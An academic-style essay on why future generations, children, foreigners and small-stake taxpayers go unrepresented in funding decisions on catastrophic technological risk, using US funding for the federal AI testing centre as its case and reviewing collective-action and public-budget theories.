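# Representation of Future Generations and Diffuse Interests in Decisions about Catastrophic Technological Risk

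## Who bears catastrophic technological risk and who decides about it

Governments decide how much danger from new technology their populations will live with and how much public money to spend on reducing it. The officials responsible answer to a small share of the people a disaster could affect. Future generations, children and residents of other countries take no part in these decisions. Most adult citizens could take part, but they have too little at stake in any one budget line to follow it. Decisions about catastrophic risk therefore raise two problems of representation, which scholars have mostly studied separately. Writers on future generations ask how a parliament can represent people who do not exist, while interest-group theorists ask why large numbers of living people fail to organise for things they want.

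On 25 June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. CAISI is a small federal office that tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a newer official name and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it tests for, under voluntary agreements with developers. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody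 could yet know the right figure. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million.

Members of Congress cast the votes, and each owes their seat to the adult citizens of one district. The White House and the industry had ways to reach them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. The AI developer OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

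Many more people have something at stake. Developers would have more of their models tested. Taxpayers would cover the cost, and $100 million a year is about 30 cents per US resident. If a test led a developer to hold back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, that decision might save people in Lagos or Jakarta, four-year-olds, or people born in 2060.

### Risk, public goods and representation

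A catastrophic technological risk is the chance that the development or use of a technology, by accident or on purpose, leads to a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity. Thresholds vary. In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) set theirs at the death of roughly 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people today), or comparable damage. They separate ongoing risks, such as nuclear war, which could happen in any year, from emerging ones, such as those from synthetic biology and AI, which may be unlikely now and become more likely later. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Asteroids and natural pandemics are not technological risks, but governments buy protection against them in much the same way, so their budgets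 are a useful comparison.

Much of the danger from a technology is an externality, meaning an effect on people outside the transaction that produced it. For example, a developer and its customers agree on a price for access to an AI model. Someone killed in an attack planned using the model had no say in that agreement, and the price did not reflect the loss.

Reducing such a danger creates a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, contrasts public goods with club goods such as satellite networks, which many people can use at once but whose owners can turn people away, and with common goods such as ocean fish, which are open to all but run out. The paper argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the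 full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Governments are similarly tempted to do too little, since each can wait for another to pay.

The term "public good" fits the reduction in risk better than it fits everything a testing office produces. Anyone can use a test report that the government publishes, but a report that only the developer and a few officials see is closer to a club good. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

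An interest group is an organisation that tries to influence public policy without running its own candidates for office. Lobbying is the part of that work done through direct contact with legislators or officials about a decision. Political representation in a democracy differs from both because it requires the represented to authorise someone to act for them and to be able to hold that person to account later, usually by voting in both cases. Obernolte's constituents can do both. If a foundation pays a lobbyist to argue for people who will be born next century, the lobbyist may argue well and sincerely, and may even change the law. But those people did not choose the lobbyist and cannot dismiss one who gets their interests wrong, so the lobbyist is at most a proxy representative.

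### Four absent groups

The absent people are in different situations, which the common label "unrepresented" hides. Under US federal law, members of each group have the following means of acting on a decision by Congress.

| Group | Vote | Organise | Pay for political work | Sue | Punish the decision later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | No | No | No | No; living people would have to bring the case | Only once born and adult, when those who decided may be long gone |
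| Children | Not until 18 | Yes, with limited independence | Yes, but few have much money | Through a parent or another adult | Yes, after a wait of up to 18 years |
| Taxpayers with small individual shares | Yes, if they are citizens | Yes, but the effort costs each of them more than the share at stake | Yes | Rarely; federal courts reject most suits that rest only on having paid tax | Yes, at the next election, along with every other issue |
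| Foreigners living abroad | No | Yes, mainly to press their own governments | No campaign donations; they may hire lobbyists, subject to disclosure rules | Rarely; the government is immune from most claims over injuries abroad | Only through their own governments |

Taxpayers have nearly every right in the table but little reason to use them over a sum of 30 cents. Their interest is diffuse, because very many people share it and none of them gains enough to make acting alone worthwhile. Future people could have an enormous stake, but no reform of voting or campaign finance would let them act on it, because they do not exist yet.

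Politicians often count children among "future generations", but for catastrophic risk this is a mistake. A child born in 2026 has a fair chance of being alive in 2100, so a danger that might arrive within a few decades threatens children who are already alive and have relatives who vote. Parents can and do act for their children, but nobody alive today is a parent of someone who might be born in 2300.

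The groups also overlap (a ten-year-old in Nairobi belongs to two of them), but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Jones and colleagues give two reasons why governments neglect these risks: a single country bears the costs of prevention while the benefits spread across the world, and many of the beneficiaries do not exist yet and so have no say. Both seem right. A treaty that shared the costs among governments would address the first problem but not the second, because the signatories would still answer only to living people.

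The last two columns of the table also assume that somebody will be left to complain, and that assumption fails in a catastrophe. Lawsuits work tolerably well for a polluted river because most of the victims survive and the polluter can often pay. After 800 million deaths, no company could pay the damages, and there might be no functioning court to award them. After human extinction, there would be no voters either. People who want protection from risks of this size therefore have to ask for it beforehand, when they can point only to a probability and not to victims.

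### Rules, spending and the two steps of a budget

They can ask for safety rules or safety spending. Safety rules are legal duties on the developers or users of a technology, and they cost the public budget little. Safety spending is public money used to reduce catastrophic risk, for example through testing, research, monitoring and stockpiles.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. Most of the cost of this rule would fall on a handful of companies, which would feel every week of delay, while the cost of a bigger testing budget would be spread across well over 100 million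 taxpayers, who would not notice it. Lobbying over the two should therefore differ, so evidence that someone lobbied for mandatory testing does not show that anyone lobbied to fund the testers' salaries.

The review requirement and its funding depend on each other. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time. If campaigners won the requirement but not the money for enough reviewers, it would do little more than delay releases by a month or two.

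Federal funding normally takes two laws. An authorisation sets up or continues a federal programme and may name a sum for it, and an appropriation allows the agency to commit money from the Treasury. As the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2020) explains, an authorisation provides no funding by itself. Any sum it names is a recommendation to the legislators who write the spending bills and, under the chambers' rules, a ceiling on what they may provide. Congress can also appropriate money before passing a specific authorisation, because House rules accept a broad grant of authority to an agency as sufficient. For example, it appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for 2026 before passing any law that established the centre by name.

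Sums attached to the same office can therefore mean different things. The $20 million in the June bill was a proposed authorisation, and the $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 appears to be one too. The larger sum comes from a broader AI bill that House Republicans hoped to pass before the new Congress in January, which the Russian newspaper Vedomosti covered in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The White House requested $27 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), but Congress can ignore a president's request. As of November, the centre was still operating on $10 million a year.

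Different people also handle the second step, appropriations. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes how 12 subcommittees in each chamber draft one spending bill each. The subcommittees study the president's request, usually question agency officials at hearings, and invite other members of Congress to submit requests, which can name a sum for a particular programme. An outside group that wants money for model testing has to persuade a member to file such a request or persuade the subcommittee directly.

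CAISI also has to compete for money with other programmes. NIST is funded through the same bill as federal prisons, weather satellites, NASA and the 2030 census. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular discretionary funds for that bill, of which CAISI would receive about one dollar in every 3,000 at the White House's figure. Authorising the centre took no money from other programmes, which may partly explain why the Science Committee agreed on it unanimously. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), but that split was over the whole bill and is little evidence of disagreement about CAISI.

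Budget delays favour programmes that already have money. When Congress does not finish its spending bills on time, it usually passes a stopgap based on the previous year's amounts. One such measure kept the Energy Department's funding at its 2026 level until 11 December, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Under this system, a small programme with many supporters but no determined advocate will tend to stay small without anyone deciding that it should.

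### The missing demand

The committee chairman, the bill's sponsor, the president's science adviser and a leading AI company all wanted CAISI to have more money. A lower risk of global catastrophe is worth something to nearly everyone alive, and in this case the cost was a few cents per person. Yet few people have organised to ask for money to reduce catastrophic risks.

There are several possible explanations. People may free ride, enjoying the protection while leaving others to demand it. Much of the benefit may go to people who do not exist yet. Politicians may expect no reward for preventing a disaster, since voters will never see it. A possibility less favourable to advocates of safety spending is that many people doubt the danger, or doubt that a government office could do much about it, and so see no reason to demand protection.

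The explanations predict different things. If the main obstacle is that future people are not represented, protection against dangers that mostly threaten the living, such as the next pandemic, should attract strong lobbies. If it is free riding, those lobbies should be weak, except where a company, profession or wealthy donor has enough at stake to fund one alone. If it is disbelief in the danger, demand for protection should rise after a disaster or near miss, when the danger is hardest to doubt.

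## Why large groups with small individual stakes rarely organise

Scholars have developed the free-riding explanation in the most detail. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes an early version from the economist Vilfredo Pareto's writing on import tariffs. Pareto expected that if a measure took one franc from each of a thousand people and gave the thousand francs to one person, that person would work hard for it and the thousand would resist weakly.

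The American economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that even if everyone in a large group wants the same thing and agrees on how to get it, self-interested members will not contribute unless somebody forces them to or rewards them separately for doing so. He was responding to political scientists who assumed that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it.

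### When one member will pay alone

Suppose the property owners of a town want a tax cut. Call its value to all of them together V, and the cost of lobbying for it C. One owner receives a fraction F of the group's gain, so the cut is worth F × V to that owner. Paying for the whole campaign leaves the owner better off if F × V is greater than C, which is the same as

F > C / V

If the tax cut is worth $1 million to the owners together and the campaign costs $50,000, then C / V is 5%. Someone who owns a tenth of the town's property will pay for the campaign alone, and the other owners will get the cut without paying. If 1,000 households own equal shares instead, each stands to gain $1,000 and none will spend $50,000.

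Even the big owner stops lobbying too early for the group. Spending another dollar is worthwhile for that owner only if it brings the group at least $10, because $9 of the $10 goes to the neighbours. The group as a whole would gain from more lobbying until another dollar brought in only $1. In Olson's terms, with T for the size of the tax cut, the owner stops where F × dV/dT = dC/dT, while the best stopping point for the group is where dV/dT = dC/dT. Small groups therefore tend to get less of a shared benefit than would be best for them, and their largest member pays a disproportionate share of the cost.

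Olson sorted groups by whether any member would contribute to a shared good. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to justify providing it alone. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice who contributes, so they may or may not reach an agreement. In a latent group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts when a member gives nothing, and members have no reason to give.

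Olson argued that groups become less likely to organise as they grow. Each member, and any small subset that might act together, gets a smaller share of the gain, while the initial cost of organising rises. He ended his book with the "forgotten groups" that have no lobby, among them taxpayers, consumers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace".

### What a $100 gift returns

A hypothetical example shows how much private and public returns can differ. Suppose a safety measure would bring the United States a net benefit of $250 billion, or about $758 for each of its 330 million residents, and a $10 million lobbying campaign would raise the measure's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign's expected benefit to the country is 1% of $250 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is 250 times its cost.

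Suppose one resident considers giving $100. That is one part in 100,000 of the campaign's funding, so if the effect is proportional, the gift raises the measure's chance of passing by one in ten million.

| | Value if the measure passes | Expected return on a $100 gift |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | $250 billion | $25,000 |
| The giver | $758 | $0.000076 |

The giver gets back less than a hundredth of a cent, which is worth less than the time it takes to read one email about the measure. A self-interested giver would need $1 billion at stake to break even. Hardly any household has that much at stake, but a large firm might. Olson's condition gives the same threshold, since C / V is $10 million divided by $2.5 billion, or 0.4%, and 0.4% of $250 billion is $1 billion. If the benefit were split equally among 200 companies instead of 330 million people, any one of them could sensibly pay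 for the whole campaign.

A higher personal stake does little to make contributing worthwhile for an ordinary giver. Someone certain that the measure would save their life, which they valued at $10 million, would get back only $1 on the $100. Olson conceded in a footnote that a tiny share of an infinite benefit could justify a contribution, and thought this might explain some utopian movements. But few people treat even their own survival as infinitely valuable, since most accept the risk of driving.

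Generosity makes far more difference. A giver who values a dollar gained by a stranger at 0.4 cents would break even, because 0.4% of $25,000 is $100. Many people probably care about their fellow citizens at least that much. Free riding is therefore a good explanation of why selfish people do not give, but a weaker one for generous people. The generous may never have heard of the measure, may think other causes are more urgent, or may doubt that anyone can know how a campaign would change the measure's chances. That doubt is reasonable, since the one percentage point is the least certain number in the example.

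### Lobbying as a by-product

Some large groups do have powerful lobbies. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are private rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes to the group's effort. His plainest example was the state. Patriotism is a strong motive, yet no major modern state has funded itself through donations, so governments make people pay taxes.

An organisation that only lobbies cannot tax people and has little to sell them. One that already provides other services to its members can collect dues for those and spend part of the money on politics, making its lobbying a by-product. On Olson's account, American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for help with malpractice suits and partly for its journal, which 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. University teachers also had common interests, but they got their journals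 and conferences from separate learned societies, and their political association never gained comparable power. The American Farm Bureau, the leading farm lobby, recruited through government advisers, co-operatives and insurance companies, and its membership often grew when its policies were unpopular.

Most industries contained few enough firms to organise voluntarily, so business did not need such a device. Olson cites a congressional index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s. Excluding Native American tribes, it listed 1,247 organisations, of which 825 represented business.

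Olson also named a result that would count against his theory. The National Farmers Organization was trying to raise prices by persuading farmers to withhold produce, without offering them any private reward. Its strikes had failed so far, but a lasting success without violence or other selective incentives would have tended to refute it.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Whether a measure is adopted also depends on who bears its costs. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics, according to whether people see a policy's benefits and costs as concentrated on a few or spread over many.

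| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | A US law that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | Civil Aeronautics Act (1938): regulators could keep new airlines out, and passengers paid the higher fares |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (1966): carmakers had to meet federal safety standards |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | National Labor Relations Act (1935): unions gained rights against employers |
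| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Social Security Act (1935): payroll taxes on workers and employers paid for old-age pensions |

Olson's theory predicts client politics well. It accounts less well for laws like the 1966 act, which carmakers had strong reasons to fight and whose beneficiaries, motorists, were a latent group. Wilson attributed such laws to policy entrepreneurs, who stir up public feeling by exposing a scandal or seizing on a crisis, and put opponents on the defensive. For car safety, the entrepreneur was the lawyer Ralph Nader, whose case gained force when it emerged that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him.

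Safety rules, such as the mandatory reviews in Gottheimer's bill, mostly belong to entrepreneurial politics, and safety spending mostly belongs to majoritarian politics. A spending proposal should therefore face less opposition than a rule. But without a fight, an entrepreneur has no company to expose and no hearing that reporters want to attend. The Social Security Act passed during a depression in which millions feared a penniless old age. A majoritarian measure that few people are thinking about lacks that public pressure, unless the agencies and contractors that would receive the money push for it.

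### Whether size itself is the obstacle

The most criticised part of Olson's theory is its claim that larger groups are more likely to fail. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that size hurts a group only when the cost of the benefit rises with the number of people sharing it. In one of their examples, the members of a university department share computer terminals. A department of 100 needs ten times as many as a department of 10, so a $500 terminal benefits its buyer only a tenth as much in the larger department.

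Lobbying to get a law passed costs about the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a million, so a bigger group is more likely to include somebody willing and able to pay. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one computer user in 100 would pay for a network connection that everyone at their site could use. A site with 10 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a site with 100 users has about a 60% chance, and a site with 1,000 users is almost certain to include one.

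A larger group may need fewer contributors than a smaller one. If every user of a computer centre would give $5 towards a $125 program, 25 of them are needed to buy it. If the amounts vary but still average $5, the 20 most generous users can buy it in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous can in a group of 10,000.

Oliver and Marwell make one exception: group size is irrelevant when a benefit is so expensive that nobody in the group is willing and able to pay for it. The hypothetical safety measure is such a case if everyone is selfish. It is hard to fund because each person's $758 benefit is tiny beside the $10 million cost, and that would still be true if only a million people benefited by $758 each. One person's protection from a pandemic takes nothing away from anyone else's, whereas taxpayers who want to save a fixed sum have to divide the saving, so each has less at stake the more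 of them there are.

Esteban and Ray reach a stronger conclusion with a model in which groups compete for a prize and each extra hour or dollar costs a member more than the last. The model's outcome depends on how steeply that marginal cost rises. If v(a) is the cost to a member of contributing an amount a, the elasticity of marginal cost is a × v″(a) / v′(a), the percentage by which marginal cost rises when the contribution rises by 1%.

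Suppose a group competing for a fixed sum of money doubles in size, which halves each member's share, while its rivals' contributions stay the same. At an elasticity of 1, each member halves their contribution, so the group's total does not change. At a higher elasticity, each member's contribution falls by less than half, so the total rises. If part of the prize is a public good within the group, which members need not divide, the larger group can contribute more in total even at elasticities below 1.

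This is a real objection to Olson's general claim, but the model also assumes that the first small amount of effort is no burden, so every member contributes something. That assumption fits voting and signing petitions better than giving money to a lobby. Someone who stands to gain a hundredth of a cent will not spend five minutes finding out which bill to support. Esteban and Ray themselves expect the effect to be weaker among rich groups, which can substitute money for time and tend to form small, narrow lobbies.

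Experiments and field studies also count against the idea that every additional member makes a group less effective. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a public good much as small groups did, although one person's contribution had almost no effect. *Group Size and Collective Action* finds that, among 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their community forests, medium-sized villages organised the monitoring better than small or large ones. However, the laboratory groups were far smaller than a population of 330 million strangers, and 21 villages is a small sample.

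### Patrons

If members' dues cannot support a lobby for a diffuse interest, somebody else has to pay. A patron is a wealthy person, foundation, firm or government that pays for a group's political work on behalf of others. Patrons fit awkwardly into Olson's theory, which he admitted was "not at all sufficient" for lobbies that speak for people other than their supporters. In the invented example, a patron who cares about the $25,000 return to the country, rather than their own hundredth of a cent, has good reason to give. A single patron who gives $10 million also removes the need to find 100,000 people who will give $100 each.

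Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, found that most citizen groups begin this way. Walker surveyed national membership associations in 1980 and 1981, excluding trade unions and individual companies, and received usable answers from 564. About a fifth were citizen groups, open to people of any occupation. Their finances differed greatly from those of groups whose members worked mainly in profit-making businesses.

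| | Citizen groups | Profit-sector groups |
|---|---|---|
| Received outside money to start | 89% | 34% |
| Average share of 1980 revenue from members' dues | 36% | 77% |
| Average share from individual gifts, foundations, government and other associations | 43% | 3% |

Selective incentives explained much less. Only about 15% of citizen groups offered their members insurance, for example. The main exception was the combined association of retired teachers and other retired people that became today's AARP. It grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, largely by offering medical insurance, trips and discounts.

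Walker could survey only groups that still existed, so the figures do not show how many founders looked for a patron and failed, or how many groups died for lack of one. The example of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student organisation, suggests that losing a patron can be fatal. It had more than 20,000 paying members in 1966, but its main income came from United Auto Workers union grants. When the union stopped paying, the group's staff and central organisation collapsed almost immediately. *Resources and Agendas* (2021) draws on Walker's later work and keeps the central finding that how an interest organises depends on whether it has a ready-made membership or access to patrons and other resources.

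Patronage also affects which causes are represented. Of the groups Walker surveyed, 46% of those that received government money wanted the government to do more, compared with 21% of those that received none. Walker took this as a sign that agencies fund groups that already agree with them, although groups may also adjust their views to suit a funder.

Public spending can also create lobbies. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in Walker's survey began after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. New programmes brought together officials, professionals and recipients who then had something to defend. A programme that remains a small office may never gain such defenders.

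### Politicians and unlikely allies

Voters can have some influence without organising. Denzau and Munger (1986), in *Legislators and Interest Groups*, model legislators who need both votes and campaign money to win re-election. A legislator who does a favour for an interest group loses votes if people in the district dislike it, but not if they are indifferent. Groups therefore take their requests to legislators whose voters do not care, so voters who do care are in effect represented even though they never organised.

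Olson accepted a version of this point in a later appendix, agreeing that politicians seeking votes may pass laws that help unorganised consumers. Voting requires much less of people than donating does. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would vote twenty to one to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but "would not give twenty shillings to bring it about".

The mechanism protects voters only on issues they have an opinion about. Very few have one about a $10 million budget line for testing AI models. By Denzau and Munger's reasoning, anyone who lobbied legislators about it, including an advocate of more spending, would then find them easy to persuade.

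In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), the Harvard political economist Gunnar Trumbull goes further, arguing from case studies of consumer credit, medicines, retailing and farming in several countries that diffuse interests win quite often. He argues that this is because the hard part of politics is persuading people that a demand is legitimate. A narrow industry's demands look self-serving, so it needs allies among activists or officials who can connect them to a wider public interest. The cases are good evidence that weak interests can win once a dispute is under way, but they are less informative about interests so poorly organised that no dispute began.

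### What survives of Olson's claim

Olson's claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests is wrong as a general rule. Size does little harm, and can help, when the cost of lobbying is fixed and members do not have to divide the benefit. The narrower claim about small stakes holds up much better. Where contributing takes real money or time and returns almost nothing to the contributor, self-interest will not produce a lobby. Walker's figures support this, since most citizen groups started with outside money.

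It is harder to use the theory to explain why a particular lobby is missing, because people who badly want a measure but leave the work to others look the same as people who do not want it at all. Neither group will organise. The behaviour of firms and donors who could pay for a campaign on their own is better evidence. If they believe in a danger and have enough at stake, Olson's argument gives little reason to expect them to stay out, so their absence would suggest that they doubt the danger or the proposed remedy.

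## How interest groups and taxpayers shape public budgets

Taxpayers rarely organise over a single budget line, but the towns, firms and agencies that would receive the money often do. Economists have several models of what this imbalance does to public spending. In the simplest, legislators approve projects that cost more than they are worth, because the people who gain from each one pay only a small part of its cost. Economists use other models to explain why such spending has limits. In still others, the pressure to spend comes from officials, or from voters who leave future taxpayers to pay.

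### Why a district asks for too much

Suppose national taxes pay for a $100 million road in one congressional district. If all 435 districts pay equally, each contributes about $230,000, so the district gains if the road is worth more than that to local people. A road worth $1 million to them would benefit the district, even though the country as a whole would lose $99 million.

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, showed that the same incentive makes worthwhile projects too big. Economists call this result the law of 1/n, where n is the number of districts. Let x be the cost of a project and b(x) its benefit to the district, with each extra dollar bringing less benefit than the one before. The project is the best size for the country when the last dollar spent brings a dollar of benefit, which is where b′(x) = 1. But the district pays only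 x/n, so it wants spending to continue until b′(x) = 1/n.

Suppose the first dollar spent on a project brings $2 of benefit, and the return on each further dollar falls steadily, reaching $1 when spending is $100 million and zero when it is $200 million. The total benefit of spending x is then b(x) = 2x − x²/200, with both in millions of dollars. A district that paid the whole cost would stop at $100 million, which would bring it $150 million of benefit. A district that paid 1/435 of the cost would ask for $199.8 million, although the extra $99.8 million would bring only $50 million of benefit.

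If every district gets what it asks for, each also pays its share of everyone else's projects, and the gains nearly vanish.

| Districts sharing the costs | Project each district wants | Net gain per district if all get one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $150 million | $37.5 million |
| 10 | $190 million | $9.5 million |
| 50 | $198 million | $2 million |
| 435 | $199.8 million | $0.2 million |

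The incentive is stronger if local people are paid to do the work. *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller version of the model, in which a district counts money spent inside its borders as a benefit. If local firms received $60 million of the $100 million for the road, the representative could want it even if nobody ever drove on it. Evans (2011) adds that voters normally cannot see the waste because its cost is spread so widely.

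A majority would have good reason to reject a project that helped only one district. Weingast and colleagues assumed that legislators let one another choose the projects for their own districts and pass them all as a package. In a rival model, the member who drafts the bill funds projects in just enough districts to win a majority, and the other districts still help pay.

Legislators in both models have no reason to overspend on something that benefits every district equally, because each district would get 1/n of the benefit and pay 1/n of the cost. Each representative would want the right amount, but would have little reason to spend scarce time and favours on it when a local road would do more for the district.

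### Tests of the law of 1/n

*Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Knight 2003) tests the incentive directly, using a 1998 vote in the House of Representatives on whether to strip 1,653 transport projects, worth $9.5 billion, from a larger bill. The House voted 337 to 79 to keep them. Knight matched the projects to districts and estimated what each district would pay in petrol tax. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a district's project money made its representative 16 percentage points more likely to support the projects. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of its tax cost made support 7 percentage points less likely, though this effect was statistically insignificant in several versions of the analysis.

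Knight's model predicted 87% of the votes correctly, a modest improvement over the 81% achieved by guessing that everyone would vote to keep the projects. Members also knew that the projects would survive, so some may have cast symbolic votes.

Water projects offer another test because the share that local people must pay has varied. According to Knight, DelRossi and Inman (1999), in *Changing the Price of Pork*, estimated a price elasticity between −0.81 and −2.55, so a 10% rise in the local price of a project would cut the amount legislators asked for by roughly 8% to 25%. This is good evidence that legislators want less spending when their own voters bear a larger share of the cost.

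Most researchers have instead tested the prediction that larger legislatures spend more. Chen and Malhotra (2007) collected the early results in *The Law of k/n*, and most of those results supported the prediction.

| Legislatures | Associated difference in spending |
|---|---|
| US city councils, 1990 | 1% more seats: 0.11% to 0.32% more per resident |
| Georgia county commissions, 1992 and 1997 | One more seat: 4.2% to 8.5% more per resident |
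| National legislatures with one chamber, 1971–1989 | 1% more seats: 0.17% more relative to GDP |
| Upper chambers of US states, 1960–1990 | One more seat: about $10 to $11 more per resident |
| Lower chambers of US states, 1960–1990 | No clear relationship |

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way if places with large governments create more seats to oversee them. *Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2011) addresses this problem using a Finnish law that ties the size of local councils to population. A municipality with 2,000 residents had to have 17 councillors, and one with 2,001 had to have 21. In a simple comparison across 391 municipalities between 1977 and 2002, larger councils spent more. But when Pettersson-Lidbom isolated the changes in council size that the law required, a council that was 10% larger spent about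 0.8% to 0.9% less. Estimates for Sweden were similar but very imprecise.

*The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (2022), a meta-analysis by Freire's group, pooled 30 studies and found no reliable effect in either direction. The average effect of lower-chamber size on spending per person was 0.022 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.256 to 0.299). Results varied greatly between studies. All four studies that used sharp legal cut-offs like Finland's found that larger legislatures spent less, while results for single-chamber legislatures came closer to the original prediction that larger legislatures spend more.

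This is strong evidence against a general rule that more seats mean more spending, but weaker evidence against the incentive behind it. Finnish councillors represent the whole municipality, so they have no district to favour. In the invented example, going from 50 districts to 435 raises the size of each project by less than 1%, so adding seats to an already large legislature should change little even if the theory is right. The studies of road votes and water projects are more direct evidence of how legislators behave, and they support the theory.

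### When taxpayers push back

Taxpayers' resistance limits how much organised groups can take from them. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) attributes this limit to deadweight cost, the loss that taxes and subsidies cause beyond the money they transfer. For example, a tax on wages may lead someone to turn down work they would otherwise have taken, so that person loses the income and the government collects nothing from it.

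Suppose a small transfer costs taxpayers $1.10 for every dollar the government raises, and recipients gain 90 cents from it. As the transfer grows, people change their behaviour more to avoid the tax or qualify for the subsidy. At some point taxpayers may lose $1.50 and recipients gain only 60 cents. Taxpayers then have more reason to oppose the next increase, and recipients have less reason to lobby for it. Becker argues that this competition also favours policies that correct market failures, because their winners gain more than their losers lose.

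The end of US airline regulation fits this account reasonably well. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the controls that had protected airlines since 1938, after economists and politicians of both parties attacked them as wasteful. But taxpayers can resist only the costs they notice, so Becker's mechanism probably restrains the total tax bill and very large programmes much more than it restrains individual budget lines.

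It also implies that more efficient taxes can lead to larger government, which is awkward for people who want both efficient taxes and small government. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found that countries with broad taxes at fairly flat rates had larger governments between 1973 and 1990. They argue that taxpayers resist a tax less when it does less damage.

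### Agencies that want larger budgets

The economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the US Defense Department and the federal budget office, argued that the pressure for spending comes from inside government. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer 2013) summarises his 1971 model. The head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, and the agency is the only supplier of its service. The legislature knows how much it values the service but not how much the service costs to produce. The agency can therefore offer a large amount of the service for a single sum, set just low enough that the legislature would rather pay it than go without the service.

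Given the benefits in the road example, the agency would ask for $200 million. The service would then be worth exactly what it cost, and the $50 million gain available from a $100 million budget would disappear. This could happen without any theft or waste, because the agency could work efficiently and still produce too much.

Niskanen was unhappy with that last implication and revised the model in 1975. Civil servants cannot keep money they save, so they may spend it on more staff than the job needs, which makes their own work easier. They also have reason to hide any slack, since revealing it would weaken their next budget request. Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots, who want money because they believe in the agency's work.

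Evidence for the budget-maximizing model is mixed. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared the model's predictions about demand for public services and public employees with existing research, which supported neither. Pettersson-Lidbom's results are more favourable. Larger Finnish and Swedish councils cut operating costs and public employment, over which officials have most control, but hardly changed spending on buildings and equipment. This pattern is consistent with extra councillors helping part-time politicians check what officials told them.

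Niskanen's model works best for an agency that already has staff and expertise, and whose legislature depends on it for information. The head of an office with a few dozen employees may want it to grow just as much, but has less to bargain with.

### Debt and future taxpayers

Taxpayers who are too young to vote, or not yet born, can do even less to resist. When a government borrows, current voters benefit from the spending and later taxpayers repay the loan. Many of those taxpayers are already alive. Today's ten-year-olds, for example, will help repay a 30-year bond. But governments often repay old loans with new ones, which can pass the cost on to people whose parents have not yet been born.

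Buchanan and Wagner, in *Democracy in Deficit* (1977), argue that elected politicians enjoy spending money on their constituents and dislike taxing them. They think that a belief in balanced budgets once restrained politicians. The economist John Maynard Keynes and his followers undermined that belief by recommending deficits in recessions and surpluses in booms, and politicians adopted only the deficits. According to Knowledge Problem's *Buchanan & Wagner's "Democracy in Deficit" and Its Current Applications*, the balanced-budget convention did allow borrowing for wars and other emergencies, and for long-lasting investments. The exception for investments is reasonable because future taxpayers who help pay for a dam may also use it.

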